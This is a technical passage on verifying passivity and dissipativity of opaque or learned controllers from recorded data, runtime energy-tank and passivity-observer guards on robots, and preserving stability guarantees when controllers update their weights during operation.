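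Willems' fundamental lemma, which he published with three co-authors in 2005, gives a condition under which the windows are enough. Suppose the subsystem has $n$ states and is controllable, meaning that its input can steer the state anywhere. If the input is persistently exciting of order $L+n$, every input-output pair of length $L$ is a weighted combination of recorded windows. For a sampled version of the double lag and windows of 20 samples, the required order is 22, so a recording of 43 samples can be enough.

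The data can come from several separate recordings instead of one continuous one. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) proves a version of the lemma for several recordings that are varied enough when taken together. *Data-driven dissipative verification of LTI systems* (2023) uses multiple recordings to test dissipativity, with a two-joint robot arm as the example.

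### A matrix test over a finite horizon

Let the columns of $W$ be the recorded windows of inputs and outputs, so that every possible pair has the form $W\alpha$ for some list of weights $\alpha$. The total supply over the window is then $\alpha^\top W^\top\Phi W\alpha$, where $\Phi$ contains the coefficients of the supply rate for each sample. To make the subsystem start from rest, the first few samples of the combination must be zero. The number of zeros must be at least the lag, which is the number of consecutive samples needed to determine the state. If the columns of $K$ span all the weights with this property, the test is

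$$K^\top W^\top\Phi WK\;\succeq\;0,$$

where $\succeq0$ means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. It passes exactly when no input over that horizon can extract supply from a subsystem at rest.

Maupong, Mayo-Maldonado and Rapisarda introduced the idea of testing dissipativity from a single recording in 2017. According to *Determining optimal input-output properties* (2020), their test leads to a nonconvex optimization problem that is generally very hard to solve. In *One-shot verification of dissipativity properties from input-output data* (2019), Romer, Berberich and colleagues reduced the test to checking one matrix. The 2020 paper extends this check to integral quadratic constraints (IQCs).

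A subsystem can pass a passivity test over a finite horizon and fail it over a longer one. For example, $y_t=u_t-2u_{t-50}$ passes for every horizon up to 100 samples but fails at 101. With input pulses of 1 at steps 1, 51 and 101, the outputs at those steps are $1$, $-1$ and $-1$, so the total supply is $-1$.

### A proof for every horizon

Koch, Berberich and Allgöwer (2020), in *Provably robust verification of dissipativity properties from data*, remove the horizon by looking for a storage function. An outsider can't measure the internal state, but in a linear subsystem the last $l$ inputs and outputs determine it if $l$ is at least the lag. They stack these samples into an extended state $\xi_t$ and look for a storage function $V=\xi^\top P\xi$ with $P\succeq0$. If $\Xi$ collects the recorded extended states, $\Xi_+$ the same states one step later, and $U$ and $Y$ the inputs and outputs,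 the condition is

$$\Xi_+^\top P\,\Xi_+-\Xi^\top P\,\Xi-\begin{pmatrix}U\\Y\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\Pi\begin{pmatrix}U\\Y\end{pmatrix}\preceq0,$$

where $\Pi$ is the matrix of the supply rate. Each diagonal entry compares the change in $V$ at one recorded step with the supply at that step. The other entries extend the comparison to combinations of steps, and so to signals that nobody recorded.

If a solver finds $P$ and the input was persistently exciting of order $n+l+1$, the subsystem is dissipative over every horizon. If no $P$ exists, the subsystem isn't dissipative, even if the input wasn't persistently exciting. For the sampled double lag, the required order is 5, so nine noise-free samples can be enough to determine whether it is dissipative.

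Testing a property directly requires data at least as informative as building a model does. *From time series to dissipativity of linear systems with dynamic supply rates* proves that, when all we know about a linear system is that it is controllable and an upper bound on its lag, data can certify passivity or a gain bound only if they identify the system uniquely. Otherwise some part of the response remains undetermined, and a system in which that part is large enough to violate the property also fits the data. For example, if an engineer always applies equal signals to the two inputs of a static controller, the data don't determine how it responds to a difference between them, so a controller that amplifies the difference a thousandfold fits equally well.

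### Noise and a two-tank experiment

When the data are noisy, many linear systems fit the same recording, and a certificate must cover all of them. *Verifying dissipativity properties from noise-corrupted input-state data* (2020) covered a larger set than necessary. Koch and colleagues describe the set exactly, using an assumed bound on the noise, and check all its members with one LMI whose number of unknowns doesn't grow with the length of the recording. *Data-driven dissipativity analysis* (2021) uses a related tool, the matrix S-lemma, to obtain necessary and sufficient conditions for dissipativity from noisy measurements of inputs and states.

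Koch and colleagues tried their method on two water tanks. A pump fills the first tank, which drains into the second. They varied the pump voltage around a steady state and recorded both water levels every 0.4 seconds for 18 seconds. The gain is from the voltage to both levels, and the input index is from the voltage to the second level. The last column of the table gives the small-gain theorem's limit on the gain of a system connected in feedback with the tanks.

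| Method | Gain | Input index | Counterpart's gain must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| physical model with fitted parameters | 6.85 | −0.515 | 0.146 |
| linear model fitted by least squares | 5.20 | −0.588 | 0.192 |
| data-based bound, assumed noise at most 0.008 | at most 7.92 | at least −0.99 | 0.126 |

A counterpart with a gain of 0.17 would pass the small-gain test under the least-squares model, although the product of the gains is 1.16 under the physical model. It would fail the test under the data-based bound.

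That bound depends on the assumed noise level. No linear system with a finite gain fitted the data at 0.0077 or less, and so many systems fitted at 0.0115 or more that the method found no bound. Although Koch and colleagues say that these limits give a reasonable interval for the noise, the data can only rule out values that are too small. If the actual disturbance reached 0.010, the recording could still be consistent with 0.008, and the bound of 7.92 could be wrong. The tanks are also slightly nonlinear, because the outflow depends on the square root of the water level, so the noise bound has to cover the difference between the tanks and a linear model.

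The experiment used measurements of the full state. Koch and colleagues also tested their method in simulation with only noisy inputs and outputs. It worked well when they knew the lag exactly and the lag times the number of outputs equalled the number of states, but they found no reasonable bounds when they overestimated the lag. This is a serious restriction because a buyer of an opaque product usually doesn't know the lag.

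### From recordings to a network test

Sandoval-Carranza, Machado and Schiffer (2025), in *An Input-Output Data-Driven Dissipativity Approach for Compositional Stability Certification*, use recordings to test an interconnection of linear subsystems. Each subsystem's owner reconstructs a minimal linear model from noise-free recordings, and a solver computes a separate pair of passivity indices for each channel. Owners of connected channels exchange only these indices and check that $\rho_1+\nu_2$ and $\rho_2+\nu_1$ are not negative. The example compares the indices before and after one area of a simulated four-area direct-current microgrid loses its generator.

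The rule is hard to satisfy in discrete time if an output responds one step after its input, as in their model. When such a subsystem is at rest and receives a first input $u$, its output is still zero, so the supply is $-\nu|u|^2$. This supply must be at least the energy that the input stores, so $\nu$ must be negative. Every channel therefore has a shortage of input passivity, and its counterpart needs a positive output index to compensate.

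### Choosing the next input from the last response

If an engineer can repeat experiments, each response can determine the next input. The power method estimates the gain of a linear subsystem with one input and one output in this way:

1. Apply an input $u$ to the subsystem at rest and record the output $y$.
2. Play $y$ backwards into the subsystem, again from rest, and record the result.
3. Reverse this result in time, scale it to the energy of $u$, and use it as the next input.

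The two passes multiply each part of the signal by the square of its gain, so the part with the highest gain soon dominates. Suppose the input contains two sine waves of equal size, and the subsystem amplifies one by 3 and the other by 1. The ratio of output size to input size is 2.24 in the first round, 2.98 in the second and 2.9998 in the third.

A similar search finds the input index over a given horizon. The engineer averages the response to $u$ with the time-reversed response to the time-reversed $u$. This average is the direction in which $\int u\cdot y\,dt$ grows fastest, so the engineer moves the input in the opposite direction and rescales it.

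Each ratio measured in these searches is a lower bound on the gain, and each measured supply is an upper bound on the index, so stopping early makes the subsystem look safer than it is. Koch and colleagues add that such methods need repeated access to the subsystem and give at most asymptotic guarantees when the data are noisy. These methods are better suited to finding violations than to proving that none exist.

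### What a nonlinear subsystem requires

Without further assumptions, we cannot infer from finite data how a nonlinear subsystem responds to untested inputs, because its response could change abruptly between any two tests. A Lipschitz bound $\lambda$ rules this out by guaranteeing that two inputs that differ by $\delta$ produce outputs that differ by at most $\lambda\delta$, where each difference is measured as the square root of its energy.

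Suppose every tested input has size 1 and delivers a supply of at least $\sigma$ over the test. An untested input of size 1 within $\delta$ of a tested one then delivers at least

$$\sigma-2\lambda\delta .$$

One $\lambda\delta$ covers the change in the input and the other the change in the output. With $\delta=0.1$, if every test delivers a supply of at least $0.2\lambda$, then no input of size 1 extracts supply over this horizon.

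The number of tests is the obstacle. Covering all ten-sample signals of size 1 to within 0.1 takes at least two billion tests, and for 20-sample signals the lower bound is ten billion times as high. Signals of other sizes need further tests. Koch and colleagues say that the methods for general nonlinear systems require large or even huge numbers of trajectories.

The buyer also needs a value for $\lambda$. A neural network's weights give a bound on it, but the buyer of an opaque product cannot see them. If zero input gives zero output, $\lambda$ is already a gain bound, because the distance between an input and zero is the input's size. Testing can then only tighten a bound that someone has already supplied.

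A subsystem known to be polynomial needs far less data. A cubic polynomial in ten variables has 286 coefficients and one in 20 variables has 1,771, so about that many well-chosen, noise-free measurements determine it. This helps with some physical plants, but a network of ReLU or tanh neurons isn't a polynomial. In *Data-driven Dissipativity Analysis of Linear Parameter-Varying Systems*, Verhoek, Berberich and colleagues (2023) instead assume that the subsystem is linear, with coefficients that depend on a measured "scheduling" signal. One recording can again be enough if it includes this signal, but in a sealed controller the signal may be internal and so unavailable to record.

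Other methods learn a function of the state, which the buyer of an opaque controller can't see. *Learning about passivity from data* (2025) uses a linear program to compute a storage function from recorded inputs, outputs and states. In *Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data*, Tacchi, Lian and Jones (2024) learn a piecewise affine Lyapunov function without a model or a simulator.

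### How much 1,375 passes prove

Statistical testing avoids the growth with dimension by proving less. The engineer draws test inputs at random from a chosen distribution, resets the subsystem before each trial, and records only whether it passes. If the true probability of failure were 1 per cent or more, the chance of 1,375 independent passes in a row would be at most

$$0.99^{1375}\approx 0.000001 .$$

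After 1,375 passes, the engineer can therefore claim a failure probability below 1 per cent, using a procedure that approves a worse subsystem at most once in a million. Claiming a probability below 0.1 per cent takes 13,809 passes. The required number of passes doesn't depend on the number of states or on whether the subsystem is linear, so the method works for any neural controller.

But the 1 per cent refers to the test distribution, and the inputs in a closed loop don't come from that distribution. Consider a static neural controller that gives the right sign for every measurement except those between 1.99 and 2.01, where its output dips to $-0.06$. If the engineer draws measurements evenly from $-10$ to 10, 0.1 per cent fall in the faulty band. The controller has a 25 per cent chance of passing all 1,375 trials, and the resulting claim of a failure rate below 1 per cent is true.

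In the earlier example, a wrong-sign output of $-0.05$ held the measurement of the passive lag $dx/dt=-0.025\,x+u_2$, $y_2=x$, at 2. If the controller is connected to this lag and the measurement starts at 5, the lag's decay and the controller's correct outputs lower the measurement until it reaches the faulty band, where it stays. The same happens from every start above the band, even though inputs in the band are rare in the tests.

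Testing complete closed-loop runs would reveal this fault, as long as the starting states in the tests resemble those in use. But the result would apply only to that loop, so it wouldn't be a local certificate.

### What the recording may leave out

Even the strong results for linear subsystems depend on an upper limit on the lag, and no recording can confirm one. If a product responds to an input an hour later, a ten-minute test will miss the response. The limit has to come from the supplier or from knowledge of the hardware.

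Assuming controllability rules out hidden modes, which are internal motions that the port input can't excite. Suppose a product adds to its output an internal signal that grows by 0.1 per cent per step. If the signal is exactly zero during the test, the recording looks normal. If a power disturbance later sets it to 0.001, it reaches 1 after about 6,900 steps. A hidden mode can also be invisible at the output until it drives some internal component to its limit.

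Saturation can change the behaviour just outside the tested range. Consider an unstable process with an internal stabilizing controller whose action is limited to $\pm1$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x-\mathrm{sat}(2x)+u,\qquad y=x,$$

where $\mathrm{sat}$ cuts off values beyond $\pm1$. Starting from rest, this product behaves exactly like the single lag $1/(s+1)$ for every input within $\pm0.5$, so tests in that range show a passive subsystem with a gain of 1. A constant input of 0.51 pushes $x$ past 0.5, where the internal controller has no strength left, and the output then grows without limit. To rely on the tests, the engineer has to prove that the loop keeps the port input within $\pm0.5$ and that the product starts from rest.

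Finally, a test applies only to the software version tested. If the supplier changes the network's weights, earlier passes don't count towards the 1,375 for the new version. For a controller that learns during operation, every update restarts the count, so the operator would have to stop the learning to complete the trials.

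## Enforcing passivity at runtime with energy tanks and passivity observers

A runtime guard at the controller's port keeps a running total of the energy that crosses the port and changes the controller's output before the total violates the passivity inequality. The guard only has to handle signals that actually occur, which avoids using tests to predict how the controller will respond to signals that nobody has applied yet.

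### Why two port signals are enough

Suppose the port signals are a velocity $v$ and a force $f$, with signs chosen so that $fv$ is the power flowing into the controller. If the controller starts with nothing stored, passivity requires

$$E(t)=\int_0^t f\,v\,ds\;\ge\;0$$

at every time $t$. The controller's weights and internal state do not appear in this condition. If a guard keeps $E$ from becoming negative, the controller and guard together form a passive subsystem, and $E$ is its storage function. Nobody has to train or verify one.

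The guard can always meet the condition by setting the force to zero, because then no power crosses the port. It therefore only has to measure both signals and be able to change one of them. This holds for a neural network of any size, including one that also reacts to camera images, because the guard measures the energy at the port regardless of what caused it.

This gives plain passivity. If the guard also subtracts $\varepsilon f^2$ from the total at every moment, the result is output strict passivity.

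### The passivity observer and controller

Hannaford and Ryu (2002), in *Time-domain passivity control of haptic interfaces*, developed a runtime passivity guard for motorized handles that let a user feel simulated objects. If the simulation generates energy, for instance by updating the force too slowly, the handle vibrates. The passivity observer keeps a running total of the energy, and the passivity controller adds damping when the total turns negative.

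At sample $n$, let $f_2(n)$ be the force that the simulation requests and $\Delta T$ the sampling time. The guard computes

$$E(n)=E(n-1)+\big[f_2(n)\,v(n)+\alpha(n-1)\,v(n-1)^2\big]\Delta T,$$

$$\alpha(n)=\begin{cases}-E(n)/\big(\Delta T\,v(n)^2\big)&\text{if }E(n)<0,\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and applies the force $f_1(n)=f_2(n)+\alpha(n)\,v(n)$. The term with $\alpha(n-1)$ adds the energy that the damping absorbed during the previous sample. The following invented numbers use a sampling time of one millisecond.

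| Sample | Velocity (m/s) | Requested force (N) | $E(n)$ (mJ) | Damping $\alpha$ (N s/m) | Applied force (N) | Total after damping (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 20 | −3 | 75 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 10 | −2 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The user pushes in during the first two samples, and the simulated object pushes back during the other three. At sample 4, the requested force would return 3 mJ more energy than the user has put in, so the guard lowers the force from 20 N to 5 N.

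In *Testing Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Enabled Systems*, Hannaford, Ryu and colleagues (2002) tried the method on a handle that can exert 200 N. When a user struck a simulated block (stiffness 90,000 N/m) at about 0.2 m/s, the contact was unstable without passivity control, but with it the handle settled after about 13 bounces. The method also stabilized a remotely operated arm that struck a steel wall at 0.12 m/s. Their patent, *Time domain passivity control of haptic interfaces*, describes another test in which the simulation updated its force only 67 times per second. The contact was highly unstable until passivity control was added, which made it stable.

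### The energy tank

An energy tank keeps a similar total but starts with a budget. It sits between the controller and the robot's motors. Let $w$ be the force that the controller requests from the motors, so that $w\cdot v$ is the power they deliver to the robot. The tank has one state $x_t$ and holds the energy $T=\tfrac12x_t^2$. Its equation is

$$\frac{dx_t}{dt}=-\frac{w\cdot v}{x_t},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad\frac{dT}{dt}=-w\cdot v .$$

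Every joule the motors deliver comes out of the tank's energy $T$ and adds to the robot's own energy $H$, so the two changes cancel in the sum $H+T$. Only friction and power from outside change this sum, so the robot is passive at the point where it touches its surroundings, however the controller computes $w$.

The equation is invalid when $x_t$ is zero, so the guard sets $w$ to zero once $T$ falls to a small lower limit. Califano and colleagues show that a different formula for $T$ doesn't remove this problem. With $T=e^{x_t}$, the tank's energy is positive for every finite $x_t$, but a constant force on a free mass drives $x_t$ to minus infinity in finite time.

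Many designs also refill the tank with some of the energy lost in damping. This preserves passivity because the robot has already dissipated that energy. An upper limit on the tank's energy prevents a large reserve from building up over a long quiet period.

### Paying for a stiffer spring

Robots often imitate a spring whose stiffness changes with the task. In *A Tank-Based Approach to Impedance Control with Variable Stiffness*, Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi (2013) used an energy tank to do this on a seven-joint arm that reproduced a surgeon's needle puncture, where the stiffness depends on the layer of tissue.

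A spring of stiffness $k$ stretched by $x$ holds $\tfrac12kx^2$. Raising $k$ from 100 to 400 N/m at a displacement of 0.1 m therefore injects

$$\tfrac12\,(400-100)\,(0.1)^2=1.5\ \text{J}.$$

If the tank holds 2 J and its lower limit is 0.1 J, it can supply the 1.5 J needed for the stiffness increase and still hold 0.5 J. If it holds only 1 J, it can supply 0.9 J, so the guard can either refuse the increase or allow 60 per cent of it, which gives a stiffness of 280 N/m. A damper of 20 N s/m moving at 0.5 m/s absorbs 5 W, so the tank can recover the missing 0.6 J in 0.12 seconds of this motion.

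The same change draws no energy from the tank when the spring is relaxed, but lowering the stiffness then returns none. The adaptive controller described earlier, which gained 0.5 J per cycle by stiffening a stretched spring, can complete four cycles on 2 J of available energy if nothing refills the tank. A learning update that raises the stiffness of a stretched spring also draws energy from the tank.

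### Tanks around learned policies

Because the tank accepts any command, an engineer can add one to a trained neural controller without retraining it. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, did this in simulation with a publicly available policy that opens a door with a seven-joint arm. At each step they subtract

$$\Delta e=\max\{0,\;w_k\cdot(q_{k+1}-q_k)\}$$

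from the tank, where $w_k$ holds the motor torques and $q_k$ the joint angles. The maximum means that braking never refills the tank. To choose the initial level, they ran the policy 100 times without a tank and took the largest energy that any run used, which they call the task energy. When an external force then disturbed the arm, the policy's energy use kept growing without the tank, whereas the tank limited it.

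They also trained a policy to swing up a pendulum with the tank in place, ending each episode when the tank was empty. It reached the same average reward as a policy trained without a tank, though more slowly, and needed less energy for the task. During training, the policy without a tank sometimes used almost 50 times as much energy.

Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, train without the filter, because a filter that corrects unsafe actions keeps their consequences out of the training data. Instead, they train some policies under energy limits and end the episode when a policy exceeds them. The robot must find its way out of a maze by touch, and the policy chooses small displacements and a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 N/m.

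A policy trained without energy limits completed every simulated run when its energy use was ignored. With a budget of 6 J and a limit of 0.5 W on the power drawn from the tank, it consistently exceeded the power limit. Adding the filter removed all energy violations, and the policy still completed every run. Training under a 4 J budget led to the lowest energy use, but training under both an 8 J budget and a 0.7 W limit reduced the average success rate to 62 per cent, and results varied widely between training runs.

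On a real Franka arm, each policy trained with energy limits succeeded in all three of its trials. The policy trained without them failed one of its three trials by pressing too hard at a turn. The paper is ambiguous about whether the filter was on in that trial, and three trials per policy are too few to compare the policies.

The filter as described also leaves one source of energy unchecked. It freezes the stiffness when the tank is empty, but the policy can still move the spring's equilibrium point. If a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m starts relaxed, moving that point 3 cm stores 0.45 J, which the spring can then deliver to the robot. The power limit slows this process but does not limit the total energy added. A tank guarantees passivity only if all the energy the controller adds is drawn from the tank.

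A more recent design guards a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Cao, Li and You (2026), in *PaCo-VLA*, let the model propose a virtual mass, damping and stiffness for the robot. The guard first restricts each value to a permitted range. It then requires

$$2D-\frac{\Delta M}{\Delta t}\;\ge\;2d$$

on each axis, where $D$ is the damping, $\Delta M$ the increase in mass during a sample of length $\Delta t$, and $d$ a margin. The reason is that a growing mass holds more kinetic energy at the same speed, so the damping has to absorb the difference. Raising the mass from 2 to 3 kg within 10 milliseconds requires a damping of at least 50 N s/m plus the margin. Finally, the tank receives credit for damping losses and is charged for increases in mass and stiffness at assumed maximum speeds and displacements. If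 the balance is too low, the guard scales the change down, as in the spring example.

Of 1,000 deliberately bad proposals, 50.5 per cent violated the margin without this projection and none did with it. This test checks that the software enforces the inequality, but not that the inequality describes the physical robot. Cao and colleagues also compared controllers on a simulated connector-insertion task, with 192 attempts per controller.

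| Controller | Task success | Trials within force and passivity limits |
|---|---|---|
| fixed mass, damping and stiffness | 0% | 97.9% |
| values set by a rule | 25.5% | 100% |
| passivity observer | 25.0% | 99.0% |
| energy tank | 26.0% | 99.5% |
| PaCo-VLA | 31.8% | 95.3% |

PaCo-VLA succeeded in about 11 more trials than the plain energy tank, a difference that may be due to chance.

### How full the tank should be

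A tank with plenty of energy never intervenes, so the guarantee can be formally correct but useless in practice. For example, 100 J is enough to accelerate a 5 kg arm to 6.3 m/s, while 2 J allows only 0.9 m/s. Zanella and colleagues raise this objection and propose starting the tank just above the energy the task needs. An empty tank then also indicates that the task has gone wrong.

The measured task energy is only the maximum over a finite number of runs. If all runs are alike, the next one has about a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the largest of the previous 100, so the engineer must add a reserve or accept occasional stops. A task with heavier or more varied objects needs a larger budget, which weakens the guarantee for the light ones. *Interactive Force-Impedance Control* (2025) uses a separate store, capped at 0.1 J, for the power exchanged in interaction, so that the store empties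 quickly when the interaction is not passive.

### What happens when the tank is empty

Setting the motor command to zero is passive, but an arm that holds itself up with its motors will fall. Gentler rules keep the current stiffness or switch the controller off gradually. Cao and colleagues use a recovery mode that lowers the stiffness and raises the damping, and neither change draws on the tank. However, their scaling rule scales all the proposed changes together, so if a proposal adds damping on one axis and stiffness on another, an empty tank blocks both.

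None of these rules lets a robot complete a task that needs more energy than the tank holds. A robot that uses 49 J for each part it lifts needs its tank refilled, and Califano and colleagues have a supervisor, a higher-level program, decide when to do this. They acknowledge that refilling the tank breaks passivity. A supervisor that adds 49 J every ten seconds still limits the average power to about 5 W, but the passivity theorem no longer applies, and the engineer has to show that the load or the counterpart absorbs that energy safely.

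### Correction that comes late

The passivity controller adds damping in the same sample in which the energy total would turn negative, so with ideal measurements and motors it prevents the violation. Its response can be delayed because energy absorbed earlier keeps the total positive. In the test with the simulated block, the first bounce absorbed energy, and the controller began to act only after eight bounces, when the later ones had used up that surplus.

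Hannaford and colleagues therefore reset the total to zero when the force stays below 0.2 N for 10 milliseconds, which indicates that the handle has left the block. The guard then acted about 200 milliseconds sooner, and the handle settled after 8 bounces instead of 13. Resetting a positive total can't break the passivity guarantee, but the reset must not erase a negative total. Resetting too often made the handle feel sluggish in free motion.

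Damping may also be too weak at low speed. To absorb 1 mJ in one millisecond, the guard needs a force of 100 N at 10 mm/s and 1,000 N at 1 mm/s, which is five times what the tested handle can produce. Any energy it can't absorb carries over to the next sample. Contact with the simulated block remained stable when the inventors limited the damping force to 20 N, but the passivity inequality does not hold while the balance is negative.

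### Sampling and sensor errors

Measurements on a robot show that passivity violations can still occur with energy tanks and passivity observers. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) reports violations at startup of 0.036 J for an energy tank and 0.033 J for a passivity observer and controller, compared with 0.002 J for its own method, which limits how far the virtual spring can stretch. In an impact test, the violations were 1.17 J for the tank and 1.01 J for the observer and controller. The tank was set to hold 1 J, so its initial charge alone cannot explain the 1.17 J violation.

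One source of error is calculating energy as force times velocity times sampling time, which assumes that velocity is constant during each sample. *Sampled- and continuous-time passivity and stability of virtual environments* (Ryu, Kim and Hannaford, 2004) removed this assumption. The formula of Zanella and colleagues uses the change in position, and is exact if the torque stays constant during the sample and the position sensor sits on the motor. But the guard can measure this change only at the end of the sample. Their policy acts 50 times per second, so a joint that applies 20 N m at 1 rad/s uses 0.4 J before the next check. The tank's lower limit has to cover the total for all joints.

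Suppressing sensor noise can also make the guard miss energy. The tested handle measures position in steps of 0.008 mm, so the smallest non-zero speed it can compute over a millisecond is 8 mm/s. The patent suggests treating speeds up to 10 mm/s as zero to suppress noise. If the energy total also uses this rounded speed, the guard does not count the 0.5 W delivered by a force of 100 N at 5 mm/s. A guard can avoid this by rounding the speed only in the damping formula and using the raw position changes for the total.

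A constant error in the force does little harm, because its contribution to the measured energy depends only on the robot's displacement from its starting point. A timing error is worse. If a filter delays the velocity by one millisecond relative to the force, a lossless spring of 1,000 N/m that swings by 5 cm at 10 rad/s appears to absorb 0.08 J per cycle. The controller can later release this energy even though the spring never absorbed it. Delays are much larger over a long communication link, where engineers use wave variables instead.

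### Harmful motion with little energy

An energy limit does not restrict how fast the energy is released. Two joules released in 10 milliseconds amount to 200 W. Power limits, like the one Zhang and colleagues use, address this problem but do not limit steady force. A spring with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, held 4 cm from its rest position, presses a trapped hand with 40 N, although no power flows while nothing moves.

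In the simulated connector trials, none of the controllers violated passivity, yet about nine of the 192 PaCo-VLA trials exceeded the force or torque limits. This happened even though PaCo-VLA monitors force separately and can stop the robot.

Califano and colleagues ask why one should add an energy tank to a controller that a separate safety rule already makes safe. The tank and the safety rule protect against different failures. A cap on force and speed can limit the harm from a single contact, but it does not prevent oscillations within those limits when the controller is connected to an unknown system. A working tank limits how much energy the controller can feed into such an oscillation.

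## Keeping the guarantee while a controller keeps learning

A controller that learns during operation changes its weights while connected to its counterpart. Projection and free parametrization can ensure that every new set of weights has a certificate, but each certificate assumes that the weights stay fixed. Changing the weights can add energy, because the new weights usually have a different storage function.

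### The energy jump at an update

Let $\xi$ be the controller's internal state and $V_k(\xi)$ its storage function after the $k$-th update, which happens at time $t_k$. Between updates, the storage rises no faster than the supply rate $w$ allows. At the update the state stays the same, but its storage changes by

$$J_k=V_k(\xi(t_k))-V_{k-1}(\xi(t_k)).$$

Adding up all the periods and all $n$ updates gives

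$$V_n(\xi(T))-V_0(\xi(0))\;\le\;\int_0^Tw(u,y)\,dt+\sum_{k=1}^nJ_k .$$

For a passive controller, this means the counterpart can extract at most $V_0(\xi(0))+\sum J_k$. If the sum of the jumps is at most some number $B$ for all inputs, the controller is as safe as a passive one that starts with $B$ more energy. If the sum has no bound, the counterpart may be able to extract unlimited energy.

Take the controller

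$$\frac{d\xi}{dt}=-0.25\,\xi+b\,u,\qquad y=c\,\xi,\qquad V=\frac{c}{2b}\,\xi^2,$$

with positive $b$ and $c$. It is passive for any fixed values. An update that halves $b$ and doubles $c$ leaves the response from rest unchanged, so no test of the frozen controller could tell the two versions apart. But if $\xi$ is not zero at the update, the output doubles and the storage quadruples. A counterpart can put in about 1 J just before the update and take out almost 4 J just after it.

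### How long to wait between updates

With no input, this storage falls like $e^{-0.5t}$. After $n$ such updates it equals $4^ne^{-0.5t}$ times its initial value, so it shrinks in the long run only if the updates are on average more than

$$\frac{\ln4}{0.5}\approx2.8\ \text{seconds}$$

apart. With an update every 2 seconds the output grows by 21 per cent per update, and with one every 4 seconds it shrinks by 26 per cent. In general, if an update multiplies the storage by at most $\mu$ and the storage decays at the rate $\lambda$, a gap above $\ln\mu/\lambda$ is enough.

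The weights in this example drift without limit, but switching between two fixed sets of weights can cause the same growth if the controller has two internal states. Suppose the storage functions for the two sets are $\xi_1^2+4\xi_2^2$ and $4\xi_1^2+\xi_2^2$. Switching from the first to the second when $\xi_2=0$ quadruples the storage, and switching back when $\xi_1=0$ quadruples it again.

The minimum gap between updates can also be enforced only on average. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) uses the standard definition, which allows at most $N_0+(t-s)/\tau_a$ updates between times $s$ and $t$. With $N_0=3$, a burst of updates can raise the storage 64-fold before it decays. The rule $\ln\mu/\lambda$ still works because it is based on the worst jump at every update. Finer calculations can justify a shorter gap, but *Converse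 Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a gap that is long enough when enforced between every two updates is too short when enforced only on average.

Disturbances keep the storage from decaying to zero, so the jumps multiply a nonzero value. If a disturbance delivers power of at most $P$, the storage satisfies $dV/dt\le-0.5V+P$ and, without updates, settles at $2P$ or less. With regular updates, the bound on the storage just after an update is higher than $2P$.

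| Time between updates | Bound, as a multiple of $2P$ |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 29 |
| 4 s | 7.5 |
| 10 s | 4.1 |

Waiting protects a gain bound but not passivity. Suppose that between updates

$$\frac{dV}{dt}\le-0.5V+\gamma^2|u|^2-|y|^2 .$$

Multiply $V$ by a factor $\varphi(t)$ that restarts at 1 after each update and grows like $e^{0.5t}$ until it reaches 4. If the gaps are at least 2.8 seconds, the drop in $\varphi$ cancels the jump in $V$, so $\varphi V$ never jumps upwards. Integrating gives

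$$\int\varphi\,|y|^2dt\le\gamma^2\int\varphi\,|u|^2dt+V(0).$$

Since $\varphi$ lies between 1 and 4, the gain of the updating controller is at most $2\gamma$. The same argument applied to passivity gives only $\int\varphi\,u\cdot y\,dt\ge-V(0)$. This allows the counterpart to put in 1 J when $\varphi=4$ and take out 4 J when $\varphi=1$, as happens in the example. The controller can supply a net 3 J at every update, however long the gaps between updates.

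### Updates without a jump

If all admissible weights share one storage function, every $J_k$ is zero and the weights may change at any time. Jang and Bridgeman (2025), in *Dissipativity and L2 Stability of Large-Scale Networks with Changing Interconnections*, prove $L_2$ stability under arbitrary switching among finitely many modes that share a storage function, if each mode's supply rate strictly penalizes the output. They combine the worst coefficients of all the modes into one gain bound. A learner can reach infinitely many sets of weights, so a similar bound for it requires limits on these coefficients that hold for every set.

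Fixing the Hamiltonian $H$ in the port-Hamiltonian controller of Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate is a simple way to share a storage function. Training can then keep changing the matrices $J$, $\Lambda$ and $G$, because their rates of change don't appear in the energy balance. The controller stays output strictly passive under any update schedule, as long as the damping $\alpha$ is adjusted together with $G$. With $H=\xi^2/2$, the one-state example would have to satisfy $b=c$, which rules out the harmful rescaling. Fixing $H$ restricts only the transient response, since $H$ doesn't affect the steady-state output.

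Resetting the internal state to zero at each update also works. Every storage function is zero there, so $J_k$ can't be positive, and the controller still satisfies any supply rate that every set of its weights satisfies. However, the reset also erases the information the state held about current conditions. For example, a controller whose internal state compensates for a constant load would briefly stop compensating for it. A static neural controller has no internal state, so it can change its weights at any time, provided that each set satisfies the same supply rate.

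Resetting works less well if the certificate covers the plant and controller together, as in Junnarkar and colleagues' method, because the engineer cannot reset the plant. The engineer can instead update the controller when the whole system is at rest, but a continuously running process may never come to rest. Earlier online learning methods for linear systems wait a number of steps between policy updates, and the wait usually grows over time, according to *Stability of Certainty-Equivalent Adaptive LQR for Linear Systems with Unknown Time-Varying Parameters* (2025). Growing gaps eventually exceed any fixed waiting time, but they also make the controller adapt more slowly.

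### Changing the weights slowly

Continuous learning replaces the jumps with a second term in the derivative of the storage. Without input,

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=\nabla_\xi V\cdot\frac{d\xi}{dt}+\nabla_\theta V\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}.$$

If the first term is at most $-\lambda V$ and $|\nabla_\theta V|\le\ell V$, the storage $V$ decreases as long as the weights change more slowly than $\lambda/\ell$. In the one-state example, the ratio $c/b$ must take at least 2.8 seconds to quadruple, the same limit as for sudden updates.

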